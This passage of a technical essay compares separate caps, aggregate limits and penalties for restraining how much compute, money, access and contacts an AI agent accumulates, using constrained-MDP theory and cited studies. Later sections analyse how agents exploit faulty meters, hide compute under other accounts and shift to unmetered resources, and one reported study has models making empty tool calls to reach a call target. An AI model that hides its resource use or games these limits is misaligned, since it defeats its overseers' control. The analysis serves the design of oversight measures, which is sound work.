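The agent completes only 0.2 of the task with the first 0.6 units of the resource, and the other 0.8 with the remaining 0.4 units. If the penalty per unit is low enough to make the first 0.6 units worth using, the rest are even more worth using.

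On a graph of the best task value against the amount of resource used, a penalty with coefficient $c$ selects the point that a straight line of slope $c$ touches first when lowered onto the curve from above. If the curve has a dent, the line rests on the edges of the dent, so no coefficient selects a point inside it. A cap is a vertical line, which meets the curve wherever the designer puts it. As *Position* points out, a designer can't check for a dent near the cap without tracing the curve there, which means solving the capped problem.

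Access to computer systems can easily produce dents. Suppose one credential lets an agent repair a single program, which is worth 2, and five credentials let it automate all the repairs, which is worth 20. With a cap of one credential, the agent repairs the single program. With a penalty of less than 4 per credential, it takes all five, and with a penalty of more than 4, it takes none. So no fixed penalty per credential will get the agent to do useful work with only a little access.

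### A task that no weighted reward produces

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring task in which even the right weights provide no guidance about what the agent should do. The agent moves one step at a time among three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise should spend as much time as possible in $R_0$. A floor on a quantity is a cap on its negative, so the same theory applies to these minimums.

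A simple policy solves the problem. At every step, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between its two possible moves, so it ends up spending a third of its time in each place.

Suppose the designer replaces the floors with a weighted reward of 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to $R_0$ whenever it can and spends half its time there. That leaves only half for the other two places, which need two thirds between them.
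- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that place and stays there.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, including one that stays in $R_2$ forever.

The weights of 1 and 1 are the correct shadow prices. Tossing a coin maximises the reward at those prices, but so does everything else the agent could do.

Their remedy is the method described earlier, in which the policy observes multipliers that keep changing while the agent works. The designer trains one policy on randomly drawn multipliers to maximise the weighted reward for whichever multipliers it receives. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this.

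In operation, $\lambda_1$ tracks the agent's accumulated shortfall of time in $R_1$. The agent leaves $R_1$ at every opportunity until the shortfall raises $\lambda_1$ above both 1 and $\lambda_2$. It then stays in $R_1$ until it has made up the shortfall. Neither behaviour meets the floors on its own, but switching between them gives an average of one third. In a larger version, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 test runs met every requirement.

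An ordinary primal-dual method also switches, but late, because it has to retrain the policy each time the multipliers change. In one run, the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, and the policy changed about 8,000 rounds later, while the shortfall kept growing.

The guarantee covers the agent's whole history of actions, not any single policy, so a designer can't freeze the multipliers at some point, deploy the corresponding policy, and rely on the guarantee to hold. Applied to a cap on compute, the guarantee would also let the agent exceed the cap for long periods if it used correspondingly less at other times. Averaging over time may be acceptable for an electricity bill, but it is a poor way to limit how many systems an agent controls at once.

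### What a zero duality gap leaves open

These failures are consistent with the theorem that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) have zero duality gap. The theorem is about the value of the best policy, but a designer needs the policy itself.

The proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on policies that choose at random, and randomising removes dents. Suppose the agent in the cosine example chooses $x = \pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and $x = 0$ otherwise. On average, it then uses 0.6 units and leaves 0.4 of the task undone, half as much as the best fixed choice under the cap. By varying the probability, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between the two ends of the curve, and this line lies over the dent.

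The straight line makes the agent indifferent again, as it was between the two jobs. At a price of 1, both ends of the line and every mixture of them have the same total after charges. The price gives the correct value, but it doesn't single out the mixture with probability 0.6. Geometrically, randomising makes the set of achievable outcomes convex, but a convex set can have flat faces, and a line with the slope of the shadow price touches the whole face.

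Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal under the caps also maximises the reward after charges at the correct prices. If only one policy maximises that penalised reward, it must therefore be optimal under the caps. If several policies tie, some of them may not be, and the researchers explain why such ties should be common. An ordinary Markov decision process with one reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but the best policy under caps often has to randomise. In those cases, the penalised problem has at least two solutions, including one that never randomises and so isn't optimal under the caps.

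According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a finite problem with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states, so an agent under four caps needs to randomise in at most four. A designer may still want to avoid randomness altogether, since an agent that acts on a coin toss is harder to explain and to hold to account. But ruling it out can reduce the reward and makes the problem harder to compute. Even finding out whether any non-random policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

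### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The theorem also assumes that the probability of each outcome of the agent's actions is known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap can be positive when those probabilities are uncertain and the designer wants a guarantee for the worst case.

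Their example has two states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in the first state, and a constraint requires it to spend some time in the second. One action keeps it in the first state. The other moves it to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and from there it always returns. The worst case for the reward is a probability of 0.75, because the agent then spends more time where it gets no reward. The worst case for the constraint is 0.25. When the discount factor is 0.5 and the discounted time in the second state must total at least 0.1, their formulas give a best achievable reward of 1.727, while the best bound from fixed weights is 1.755.

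The gap is small here, about 1.6%, but it arises even though the agent may randomise at every step. When the probabilities are known, an agent that tosses a coin once at the start of a run to choose between two fixed policies can be matched exactly by one that randomises separately at each step. But the matching policy depends on the probabilities. In this example, a single toss that commits the agent to the risky action in 45% of runs would reach 1.755. To match it, a policy that randomises at each step would have to take the risky action 37% of the time in one worst case and 42% in the other, and it can't do both.

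Ma and colleagues mention that other researchers have proved a zero gap for a different set of policies, so the result depends on which policies the designer allows. They also note that a primal-dual method might still find the best policy when the gap is positive. Their own method uses no weights. If the current policy violates a constraint, the method works to reduce that violation, and otherwise it works to increase the reward. The remaining error grows with the uncertainty about the probabilities.

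### Charging only for the excess

So far, every penalty has charged the agent from the first unit of a resource. A penalty can instead start at the cap:

$$\max_\pi \; R(\pi) - \sum_i k_i \max\big( 0,\; x_i(\pi) - b_i \big)$$

This is the separate penalties design from earlier, with a rate $k_i$ for each resource. It reproduces the caps exactly if the duality gap is zero and each resource's rate is higher than its shadow price.

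1. At the shadow prices, no policy has a Lagrangian above $P^\star$, the best reward under the caps.
2. A policy that exceeds a cap pays more for the excess than the shadow price, and unlike in the Lagrangian it gets no credit for what it leaves unused elsewhere. Its total is therefore strictly below $P^\star$.
3. A policy within the caps pays nothing and keeps its full reward, so the best such policy gets exactly $P^\star$.

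No wrong plan can tie with a correct one, because any policy that matches $P^\star$ must respect the caps. In the two-job example, suppose the agent is penalized 3 for each GPU-hour above 40, 2 for each contact above 24, and any positive rate for money and credentials above their caps. Starting from 8 jobs of each kind, one more analysis job adds 8 in value and 12 in penalties, and one more outreach job adds 5 in value and 9 in penalties. Doing fewer jobs loses value without reducing any penalty, so the agent keeps its plan. Rates of 30 and 20 would lead to the same plan, so the designer needs only a safe overestimate of each shadow price.

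A penalty of this kind can also make a point in a dent the best choice. In the cosine example with a cap of 0.6, any rate above 2 makes the capped solution the best one, even if the agent can't randomise. Going to $\pi/2$ would complete the remaining 0.8 of the task, but the penalty on the excess 0.4 units would be more than 0.8.

*Position* explicitly exempts penalties on violations from its criticism. It solves the cosine example with a related method, the augmented Lagrangian, which combines a quadratic penalty for violations with an adjustable weight on the constraint. An equivalent method, which damps the updates to that weight, found the right answer at every cap tested. Without damping, the updates oscillated or got stuck at one end.

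So a penalty fails to reproduce the caps when it charges the same rate below the cap as above it, not simply because it is soft. Unlike a hard cap, though, a threshold penalty works only while its rate stays above the shadow price. If both jobs became twice as valuable, the shadow price of compute would rise to 4, and a rate of 3 would no longer keep the agent within the cap. Each extra analysis job would earn 16 and incur a penalty of only 12.

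The designer also has to decide whether the threshold applies to average use or to each run. The indivisible project from the earlier example is worth 10 and takes 10 GPU-hours, and the cap is 5. An agent that runs the project half the time uses 5 GPU-hours on average, so a penalty on average use above the cap would be zero. If the penalty applied to each run, it would be $5k$ every time the agent ran the project, and the agent would skip the project at any rate $k$ above 2.

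Adding a threshold to a pooled penalty doesn't create a separate cap for each resource. If the designer penalizes only the amount by which the aggregate power score exceeds a limit, a high enough penalty rate has the same effect as a cap on the aggregate score. The agent can still trade one resource for another below that limit.

There is also a case for penalizing every unit equally, starting with the first. *Position* grants that a penalty may suit a quantity better than a cap when the designer wants less of it but has no clear threshold. Contacts might be an example, if writing to a twenty-fifth person is no more worrying than writing to a twenty-fourth.

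### Does one reward suffice?

The failures of fixed weights are relevant to a broader dispute over the reward hypothesis, proposed by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If it is true, a designer should be able to express any set of caps as one reward.

Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes constraints as evidence against the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a single reward. It uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a designer can find the right weights (the shadow prices), merge everything into one reward and solve that. In its counterexample, the agent starts in a left-hand or right-hand state, and only the next step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 for the task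 but −1 on a second total, which must not be negative on average. Starting on the right earns 1 on both, and staying on the left earns 0 on both. If the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time, the best policy is to move from there with probability one third. With a merged reward, the agent always moves if the weight on the second total is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At the correct weight of 1, moving and staying earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to move exactly one third of the time.

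He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, an agent under caps needs a policy under which the weights would stay the same if someone recalculated them, and the merged reward doesn't include that requirement.

Szepesvári also argues that researchers should give priority to understanding problems with a single reward. Methods built for one reward still work as a component of a primal-dual method, so improving them helps with constrained problems too. In the primal-dual method, the weights should change faster than the policy. In his small simulation, the policy settled down when they did, but kept jumping between extremes when the policy changed faster, which he says is the arrangement most of the literature uses. He had not seen a complete proof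 that his version works.

His negative result rules out translating the constraints into one reward only if the states and actions stay the same. A survey by Roijers and colleagues takes the reward hypothesis to require a translation of this kind, which he calls "a rather specific interpretation". If the designer expands the state to include how much of each resource the agent has used so far in a run, one reward can include a deduction large enough to make deliberately exceeding any cap a losing choice. Four caps on each run can therefore fit into a single reward, as long as that reward isn't just the task value minus a weighted sum of the four amounts.

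## Which design better stops an agent from shifting to another resource?

Separate caps prevent an agent from offsetting heavier use of one resource with lighter use of another, which a weighted sum allows. However, an agent that reaches one cap has a reason to do the same work with another resource. For measured resources, caps still limit this shift better than a weighted sum does, because the agent must stop at the other resource's cap. How much better depends on how easily one resource can replace another in the task.

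### Substitutes and complements

Two resources are substitutes if a tighter limit on one makes the agent use more of the other, and complements if it makes the agent use less. The same pair can behave both ways. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a small model can compensate by writing a long chain of reasoning where a large model needs only a few tokens. But longer reasoning also takes up more memory, so at some point extra tokens are useless without extra hardware.

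Economists describe this range with a production function. Leaving out the terms that He and colleagues add for model quality and human labour, it is

$$Y = \big( \delta K^{\rho} + (1-\delta) M^{\rho} \big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the quality of the answer, $K$ is hardware, $M$ is tokens and $\delta$ sets the relative importance of hardware and tokens. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the percentage by which the best ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. As $\rho$ approaches 1, $\sigma$ grows without bound and either input can replace the other at a constant rate. When $\rho$ is a large negative number, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the task needs the inputs in nearly fixed proportions.

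This elasticity is hard to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for research compute and cognitive labour from 27 yearly observations of firms. One specification gives 2.58, which makes them close substitutes. Another, which accounts for the scale of frontier experiments, gives −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. That is indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the two must be used in fixed proportions. A designer may have no better evidence than this on whether limiting compute will push an agent towards another resource.

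Money is the most general substitute for other resources. Wentworth argues in *Three Notions of “Power”* that in a fully efficient market nobody would gain by doing something themselves rather than paying for it. Real markets are less efficient, and some steps can't be outsourced. For example, an agent that is short of compute can usually buy finished results, but it usually can't buy a password it lacks.

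### The two jobs under one aggregate limit

In the earlier example, the agent does 8 analysis jobs and 8 outreach jobs under the four caps. Now suppose the designer replaces the caps with one aggregate limit, which divides each resource by its old cap and adds the results:

$$\frac{x_1}{300} + \frac{x_2}{40} + \frac{x_3}{20} + \frac{x_4}{24} \;\le\; 3.6$$

The limit is the capped plan's own score, $0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.6$, so that plan is still allowed. But the agent can do better by using the whole limit on analysis. An analysis job is worth 8 and adds $\frac{10}{300} + \frac{4}{40} + \frac{1}{20} = 0.183$ to the score, while an outreach job is worth 5 and adds $\frac{20}{300} + \frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{3}{24} = 0.267$. Analysis therefore yields 43.6 in value per point of score, compared with 18.75 for outreach, so the agent does $3.6 / 0.183 = 19.6$ analysis jobs.

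| | Cap | Use under separate caps | Use under the aggregate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $300 | $240 | $196 |
| Compute (GPU-hours) | 40 | 40 | 78.5 |
| Access (credentials) | 20 | 16 | 19.6 |
| Contacts | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Score | | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Task value | | 104 | 157 |

The agent uses nearly twice as much compute as the old cap allowed, and its score hasn't changed. It offsets the extra GPU-hours mainly by writing to 24 fewer people.

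To bring compute back down to 40 GPU-hours, the designer would have to cut the limit from 3.6 to 1.83. The agent would then do 10 analysis jobs worth 80, which is 24 less than it achieves under the caps.

Pooling still allows the agent to shift resources when the weights are the shadow prices. With those weights and a limit of 104, the agent is again indifferent between the two jobs. Thirteen analysis jobs and no outreach stay within the limit and are worth 104, the same as the capped plan, but they take 52 GPU-hours.

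### Where the pressure from a binding cap goes

A binding cap raises the value of every substitute for the capped resource, and the shadow price measures the increase. If compute has a shadow price of 2 points per GPU-hour, saving a GPU-hour is worth up to 2 points to the agent. The agent gains by switching if those 2 points exceed the combined shadow prices of the resources it uses instead.

Suppose a supplier sells partial results, each of which costs 5 dollars and saves one GPU-hour. Under the caps, the agent has 60 dollars left over and money has a shadow price of zero, so the first purchases don't displace any other work. The agent keeps buying until it reaches its 300-dollar cap, which stops it from shifting further from compute to money. It also drops outreach, which has become a poor use of money, and does 16.7 analysis jobs worth 133 in total. Money now has a shadow price of 0.27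 per dollar, and the shadow price of a GPU-hour has fallen to 1.33, the value of the 5 dollars that can replace it.

The aggregate limit has no such stopping point. A GPU-hour adds 0.025 to the score and 5 dollars adds only 0.017, so the agent buys all of its calculations. It does 24 analysis jobs worth 192, spends 720 dollars and takes 24 credentials. Both credentials and spending are now above their old caps, with spending at 2.4 times its cap.

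If the partial results come from people instead, and each GPU-hour saved takes one contact, the agent needs more of a resource that is already at its cap. It can't reach a twenty-fifth person, but the swap is still worthwhile because a contact has a shadow price of 1 and a GPU-hour has a shadow price of 2. The agent therefore gives up outreach, asks its 24 contacts for help and does 16 analysis jobs. If saving a GPU-hour took three contacts, their combined shadow price of 3 would exceed the GPU-hour's 2, and the agent wouldn't make the swap.

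The pooled design works better in an example involving access. Suppose each extra credential for a database of old results saves one GPU-hour. Under separate caps, the agent has four unused credentials and gives nothing up by using them, so it goes from 16 credentials to all 20 and gains only 6.4 points. Under the aggregate limit, each extra credential adds 0.05 to the power score and the GPU-hour it saves removes only 0.025, so the agent doesn't use it. The aggregate limit counts every unit, while a cap gives the agent no reason to economise until it is reached. If the credentials cap had been 16, the agent would have gained nothing from the database. Separate caps therefore resist substitution well only if each one is close to what the task needs.

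Sometimes a capped resource has no substitute, and then the cap also reduces the agent's use of other resources. If the designer halves the compute cap to 20 GPU-hours, the agent does 3 analysis jobs and 8 outreach jobs. Because money and access are complements to compute in this task, its spending falls from 240 to 190 dollars and its credentials from 16 to 11, even though their caps haven't changed.

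The two designs also differ in how strongly they push the agent to shift to another resource. Under a scalar penalty of 2 per GPU-hour, the agent never gives up more than 2 points to save a GPU-hour, whatever the task is worth. Under a cap, the shadow price of a GPU-hour scales with the value of the task. If both jobs become ten times as valuable, a GPU-hour is worth 20 points, and the agent has reason to try much more elaborate ways of replacing it. The other caps limit those attempts only if the designer measures whatever the agent uses instead.

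### How much each design permits

The two-job example depends on its numbers, but part of the difference between the two designs follows from geometry alone. An aggregate limit on four resources permits every combination whose four non-negative fractions add up to at most 1, where each fraction is the amount of one resource divided by the amount the agent could have if it used none of the others.

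We can find the volume of this region by replacing the four fractions with their running totals (the first, the sum of the first two, and so on). This doesn't change the volume, and it turns the region into all lists of four numbers between 0 and 1 in increasing order. The $4! = 24$ possible orders of four numbers divide the unit cube equally, so the region has a volume of $1/24$.

Now fit separate caps inside the limit. An agent may reach all its caps at once, so the four caps, as fractions, can add up to at most 1. The region they permit is a box whose volume is their product. Whenever two caps differ, replacing both with their average keeps the sum the same and raises the product, so the largest box has four equal caps of $1/4$ and a volume of $1/4^4 = 1/256$. As a share of what the limit permits, that is

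$$\frac{1/256}{1/24} = \frac{4!}{4^4} = 9.4\%$$

Caps that guarantee the aggregate limit is met therefore forbid about 90% of the combinations that limit allows. With two resources, the best caps keep half of the combinations, and with ten they keep less than 0.05%. Measuring by volume exaggerates the lost flexibility, because it counts every combination equally and an agent has no use for most of them.

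The comparison also runs the other way. If the designer starts from four caps $b_i$ and wants an aggregate limit that still lets the agent reach all of them together, the limit has to be

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i}{b_i} \le 4$$

An agent that uses only one resource can then take four times its cap. Changing the weights can't lower this limit for all four resources. Let $\theta_i$ be the share of the total score that resource $i$ contributes when all four are at their caps. An agent that uses none of the other three can raise resource $i$ to $1/\theta_i$ times its cap. Since the four shares add up to 1, at least one of them is $1/4$ or less, and the agent can take at least four times the cap of that resource.

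Even under a pooled limit, agents can substitute less when their tasks need several resources together, so they won't always reach the maximum for one resource. The limit of 3.6 would allow 144 GPU-hours to an agent that used only compute, but the agent in the example stops at 78.5 because every analysis job also takes money and a credential.

### Limits between a sum and separate caps

A designer doesn't have to choose one extreme. Both designs belong to a single family of limits, with an exponent $p$ of 1 or more:

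$$\left( \sum_i \left( \frac{x_i}{b_i} \right)^{p} \right)^{1/p} \le 1$$

At $p = 1$, the left-hand side is the ordinary sum of the four fractions $x_i/b_i$. Let $m$ be the largest of these fractions. The sum of their $p$-th powers lies between $m^p$ and $4m^p$, so the left-hand side lies between $m$ and $4^{1/p}\,m$. As $p$ grows, $4^{1/p}$ approaches 1, so the constraint approaches the rule that no fraction may exceed 1, which is the same as four separate caps.

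No member of the family lets a resource exceed its own $b_i$, but they differ in how much of several resources the agent can have at once. If it uses the same fraction of each $b_i$ for all four resources, that fraction can be at most $4^{-1/p}$, which is 0.25 for $p = 1$, 0.5 for $p = 2$ and 1 in the limit. A designer who finds this too strict can raise the right-hand side to $4^{1/p}$, so that the agent can reach all four $b_i$ at once. The agent can then take a single resource to four times its $b_i$ at $p = 1$, but only to twice its $b_i$ at $p = 2$, if it uses none of the others.

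A higher exponent discourages lopsided plans because it makes the exchange rate depend on what the agent already has. If the agent is at the limit and gives up a small part of resource $j$, measured as a fraction of $b_j$, the fraction of resource $i$ it gets in return is

$$\left( \frac{x_j / b_j}{x_i / b_i} \right)^{p-1}$$

times as large. Take an agent at 80% for compute and 20% for contacts. At $p = 1$, giving up one percentage point of contacts always buys one point of compute. At $p = 2$ it buys a quarter of a point, and at $p = 4$ it buys one sixty-fourth.

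The table below shows the effect of applying the family to the two jobs. In each row, the right-hand side is again just large enough to permit 8 jobs of each kind.

| Exponent | Analysis jobs | Outreach jobs | Task value | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ (sum) | 19.6 | 0 | 157 | 78.5 |
| $p = 2$ | 14.9 | 1.0 | 125 | 60.7 |
| $p = 4$ | 10.5 | 5.3 | 111 | 47.4 |
| Separate caps | 8 | 8 | 104 | 40 |

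An exponent of 2 removes nearly half of the excess compute, and an exponent of 4 removes about four fifths. The designer gives up some flexibility with each increase in the exponent and still has to choose the $b_i$ well.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the far end of this family inside an agent. Its method searches a tree of possible reasoning steps under separate hard budgets for tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a web search) and output tokens. It measures the remaining budget as the smaller of the two remaining fractions, so spare tokens can't offset a shortage of tool calls. An agent with 90% of its tokens but 10% of its tool calls left counts as having 10% of its budget left, where an average would give 50%. As this measure falls, the search concentrates on its most promising branches.

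### Reasoning tokens and tool calls

The best evidence on substitution in real agents is also about tokens and tool calls. An agent can work out an answer in its own text or call a program that computes it. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that for any token budget, some problems are large enough that a model with tools can carry out strategies that a text-only model can't. The text version of a calculation can grow with the size of the problem, while the program that performs it stays about the same length. The number of tokens that one tool call replaces therefore varies with problem size, and a power score that equates a call with, for example, 1,000 tokens will be wrong for most sizes.

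Trained agents settle on different mixes of thinking and tool calls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes agents that think briefly and call tools often from agents that think at length and make fewer calls. The strongest models in its experiments were of the second kind, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. But these results compare different models, so they don't show what one agent does when a designer limits its calls.

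Instructions can move a single model along the same trade-off. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that setting a numerical target, such as at least 50 tool calls, shifted Claude models from internal reasoning towards acting on their environment. Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number.

The clearest case of a limit that pushes use elsewhere comes from Lamb and colleagues, whose agents worked in a simulated world of apps. Some agents had a limited number of steps, each consisting of one turn of writing and running code, but could make any number of app requests per step. With 32 steps, agents trained under three of the budget-based rewards made about 1.5 to 1.6 requests per step. With only 10 steps, they made about 1.9. The same model trained without a budget in its reward stayed at around one. Ten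 steps at the higher rate come to 19 requests, nearly twice as many as a designer would want if the step budget was meant to limit requests to about ten. The prompts advised all the agents to combine requests, so the result reflects both prompt and training. A second cap, on requests, would have prevented this shift.

Capping one use of a resource can increase its other uses. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a language model whose users can limit the tokens it spends thinking before it answers. An early version compensated for shorter thinking by writing a longer final answer. NVIDIA removed this effect by adding training examples in which the reasoning was cut off after one or two thousand tokens but the final answer was left intact. A designer who cares about total tokens could also cap the total, since thinking and answering use the same hardware and can reasonably be measured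 in the same unit.

Tool calls and tokens can also be complements, because an agent uses tokens to read what its tools return. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents separate caps on searches and on pages opened. They also combined tokens and calls into a single monetary cost, but only to compare the agents afterwards. With caps of 100, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 opened pages per question, at a total cost of 9.9 cents. With caps of 10, it averaged 7.9 searches and 0.6 opened pages and cost 5.2 cents, while accuracy fell from 12.6% to 10.3%. The agent didn't open more pages under the tighter caps, even though it was far below the page cap.

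This is partly because a run ended as soon as either budget ran out, which left the agent no time to switch. An agent that can see how much budget remains may switch earlier. When Liu and colleagues kept the caps at 10 but showed the agent its remaining budget after every call, it opened 1.1 pages per question instead of 0.6, while searches rose only from 7.9 to 8.5. Accuracy rose to 12.8%. The agent had shifted further toward opening pages, the resource with more budget left, while staying within both caps.

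## Which design fares better when measurements are wrong or incomplete?

Searches, opened pages and tokens are easy to count, but an agent's power is hard to measure, and a designer who tries will get some of the numbers wrong. These errors matter more when the agent searches for the highest reward, because it then favours plans that use more power than the measurements show, since the penalty on those plans is too small. This is one way Goodhart's law applies to agents.

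Four kinds of error matter here:

- A **wrong weight** misstates how much power one unit of a resource gives the agent. Separate caps have no weights, so this error affects only scores.
- A **wrong cap** is higher or lower than the designer would set it with better information.
- A **faulty meter** reports more or less of a resource than the agent really uses.
- An **unmetered resource** appears in neither the score nor the list of caps.

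Both designs require the designer to get the same number of values right. Separate caps on four resources need four limits. An aggregate limit uses four weights and one limit, but only four of these five values are independent, because doubling all five leaves the constraint unchanged.

### Wrong weights and wrong caps

In the two-job example, the agent under the aggregate limit of 3.6 does 19.6 analysis jobs, using 19.6 credentials and 78.5 GPU-hours. If the designer mistakenly gives credentials half the weight they should have, each analysis job adds 0.158 to the score instead of 0.183, and the agent does 22.7 of them. It then uses 22.7 credentials and 90.9 GPU-hours, even though the weight on compute was right. Giving a resource too little weight lowers the score of every plan that uses it, so the agent does more under the same limit and uses more of the plan's other resources too. Attackers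 on the Ethereum blockchain exploited mispriced operations in a similar way.

A wrong cap has a more limited effect. If the designer sets the credentials cap at 40 instead of 20, the agent's plan doesn't change, because the plan uses only 16 credentials. If the designer sets the cap at 12, the value of the best plan falls from 104 to 88. The designer is likely to notice that loss, but may not notice a cap that is too high until something else changes. For example, with the credentials cap at 40, raising the compute cap to 80 would lead the agent to take 24 credentials, four more than the intended cap of 20.

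### A compute meter that reads half

Now suppose the weights and caps are right, but the compute meter reports only half of what the agent uses. Under separate caps, the agent can use 80 GPU-hours before the meter reaches the cap of 40. It drops outreach and does 20 analysis jobs, which use all 80 GPU-hours.

Under the aggregate limit, an analysis job now adds only $\frac{10}{300} + \frac{2}{40} + \frac{1}{20} = 0.133$ to the score. The agent runs $3.6 / 0.133 = 27$ of these jobs and uses 108 GPU-hours. The table also shows what happens if the meter always reads zero.

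| Share of compute the meter reports | GPU-hours under caps | Credentials under caps | GPU-hours under the aggregate limit | Credentials under the aggregate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 16 | 78.5 | 19.6 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 108 | 27 |
| None | 80 | 20 | 173 | 43 |

When the meter reports half of the compute actually used, the agent uses 40 more GPU-hours under caps and 29.5 more under the aggregate limit, so on compute alone this fault does more additional harm under caps. Total use is still higher under the aggregate limit because the agent was already using 78.5 GPU-hours there with an accurate meter.

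The designs differ more in how much an error in measuring one resource loosens the limits on the others. Under caps, every job still needs a credential, so the credential cap stops the agent at 20 jobs even if the compute meter reads zero. Under the aggregate limit, compute that the meter misses doesn't count toward the score, so the agent can use more of every other resource. If the compute meter reads zero, the agent takes 43 credentials, more than twice the credential cap, even though the credentials meter works perfectly.

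Suppose a meter reports only a fraction $r$ of the true amount $x_i$. In a score, the term for that resource becomes $w_i (r x_i) = (r w_i)\, x_i$, which has the same effect as setting the weight too low. Under a cap, the constraint becomes $r x_i \le b_i$, or $x_i \le b_i / r$, so the fault is equivalent to setting the cap too high.

To see how much one bad meter can matter, we can measure each resource as a fraction of its cap and set the aggregate limit at 4, the lowest value that lets the agent reach all four caps together. If one meter reads half and the others are accurate, separate caps allow a true total of $2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5$. The aggregate limit allows 8, because the agent can spend all 4 points on the resource with the bad meter and get twice as much of it as the score shows. In general, if the meters report fractions $r_1, \dots, r_4$, the largest true totals are

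$$\text{separate caps: } \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{r_i} \qquad\qquad \text{aggregate limit: } 4 \max_i \frac{1}{r_i}$$

The total under caps depends on the average error, while the total under the aggregate limit depends on the worst error. An agent won't always reach these totals if its task needs several resources, as both jobs in the example do.

A scalar penalty can be more or less vulnerable to wrong or incomplete measurements than either hard limit. If the penalty uses the shadow prices of 2 per GPU-hour and 1 per contact, and the meter records only half the GPU-hours used, the effective charge for compute falls to 1 per GPU-hour. Every analysis job then earns a surplus of 4, so the agent takes on as many as it can find. But in the version of the example with diminishing returns, the agent would stop at 12 analysis jobs and 9 outreach jobs, which use 57 GPU-hours. With the same returns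 and faulty meter, an agent under separate caps would use 56 GPU-hours.

### Reasons to hide resource use

An agent may also be able to make a meter less accurate, for example by running calculations under someone else's account. Caps give it a stronger reason to hide compute this way. Based on the shadow prices, hiding one GPU-hour gains the agent 2 points under caps and 1.1 points under the aggregate limit. The second figure is lower because a GPU-hour adds only 0.025 to the aggregate score, and each unit of that score is worth 43.6 points to the agent.

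The comparison reverses for slack resources, which the agent uses less of than its caps allow. Under separate caps, the agent gains nothing by hiding slack resources such as credentials or money. Under the aggregate limit, it gains 2.2 points by hiding a credential and 0.15 by hiding a dollar. A designer with separate caps can therefore concentrate audits on the few resources whose caps are binding, while under an aggregate limit the agent can gain by fooling the meter for any resource it uses.

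### When a sum is more accurate than its parts

Scores have an advantage when the errors are random and independent, because readings that are too high tend to offset readings that are too low. Suppose each of the four meters has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10% of its cap. A score that adds up the fraction of each cap used then has an error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4} \times 10\% = 20\%$ of one cap, because the variances add. When the agent is at all four caps, the total is 4, so the standard deviation is only 5% of the total.

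Separate caps require the designer to leave more slack than an aggregate limit does. Suppose an agent is using exactly the permitted maximum of every resource, and the designer wants to stop it by mistake in at most one run in twenty. An aggregate limit needs a margin of about 8%. With separate caps, any of the four meters can raise a false alarm, so each cap needs a margin of about 22%. An agent that learns about these margins can use the extra resources they allow. The designer can shrink the margins by measuring each resource several times. For instance, averaging four independent readings of compute halves the error.

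Errors cancel this way only if they don't affect which plan the agent chooses. Suppose the agent has 100 equally good plans, each with its own independent error in the total, and it picks the one with the lowest measured total. On average, that plan's true total is about 2.5 standard deviations higher than its measured total, or half a cap. Errors also don't cancel if they have a common cause, such as a logging system that misses everything the agent does through a subcontractor.

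### Resources that nobody measures

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an objective leaves out something that people care about. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and raising any attribute uses up some of a shared, physically limited capacity. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that rewards only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

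Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards. The proxy would go up, so the state could not have been final.

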